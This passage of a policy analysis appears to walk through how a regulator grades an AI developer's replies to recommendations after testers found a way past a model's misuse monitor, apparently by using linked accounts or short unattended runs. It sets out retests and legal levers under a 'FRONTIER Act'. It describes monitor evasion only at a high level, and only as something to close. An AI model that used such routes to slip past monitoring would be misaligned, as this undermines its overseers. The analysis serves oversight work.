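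The third answer is an open, unacceptable response. Losing three weeks would matter, because it is more than 40% of a typical lead. But the developer's team missed the weakness the first time, so its own test is poor evidence that the repair works. The argument about rival models doesn't address the repair, and every developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others. The FRONTIER Act partly rules out this excuse. It does not count a model's output as a catastrophic risk if people can find substantially the same information elsewhere, but other AI models don't qualify as a source. If the claim about the rivals is true, the regulator should send the finding to them too.

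Because the developer has refused a recommendation, the regulator must also answer by 16 March. It decides that release can go ahead, but orders outside testers to repeat the attack by 30 March, including with a series of 30-minute runs. The FRONTIER Act would allow this retest, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check whether a developer has carried out corrective actions. Until the retest, the regulator asks the developer to keep unattended mode off for unverified customers. If the developer declines, the regulator can require this only by showing that the risk meets the legal test for an emergency order.

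| Recommendation | Reply | Grade on 16 March | What happens by 30 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Combine linked accounts | Accepted | Open, acceptable response | Outside testers make 299 attempts on the repaired monitor |
| 2. Verified customers only | 30-minute limit | Open, unproven | Outside testers try a series of short runs |
| 3. Outside test before release | Refused | Open, unacceptable response | The regulator publishes the results of the test it ordered |

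If the short runs succeed, the developer must adopt the second recommendation or break its written promise. The FRONTIER Act has no specific penalty for failing to carry out a promised action. But it requires the evaluator to report within seven days of determining that a developer's earlier statement is no longer accurate, which restarts the urgent track. This is a useful defence against developers that reply without acting, provided the evaluator goes back to check.

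The developer could also avoid the issue by replacing the model. Under the bill, an emergency order covers later models made by modifying the one it names. Open recommendations should likewise carry over to modified models, and to any new model that uses the same monitor. Otherwise the developer could leave them unanswered until it launched a successor in May.
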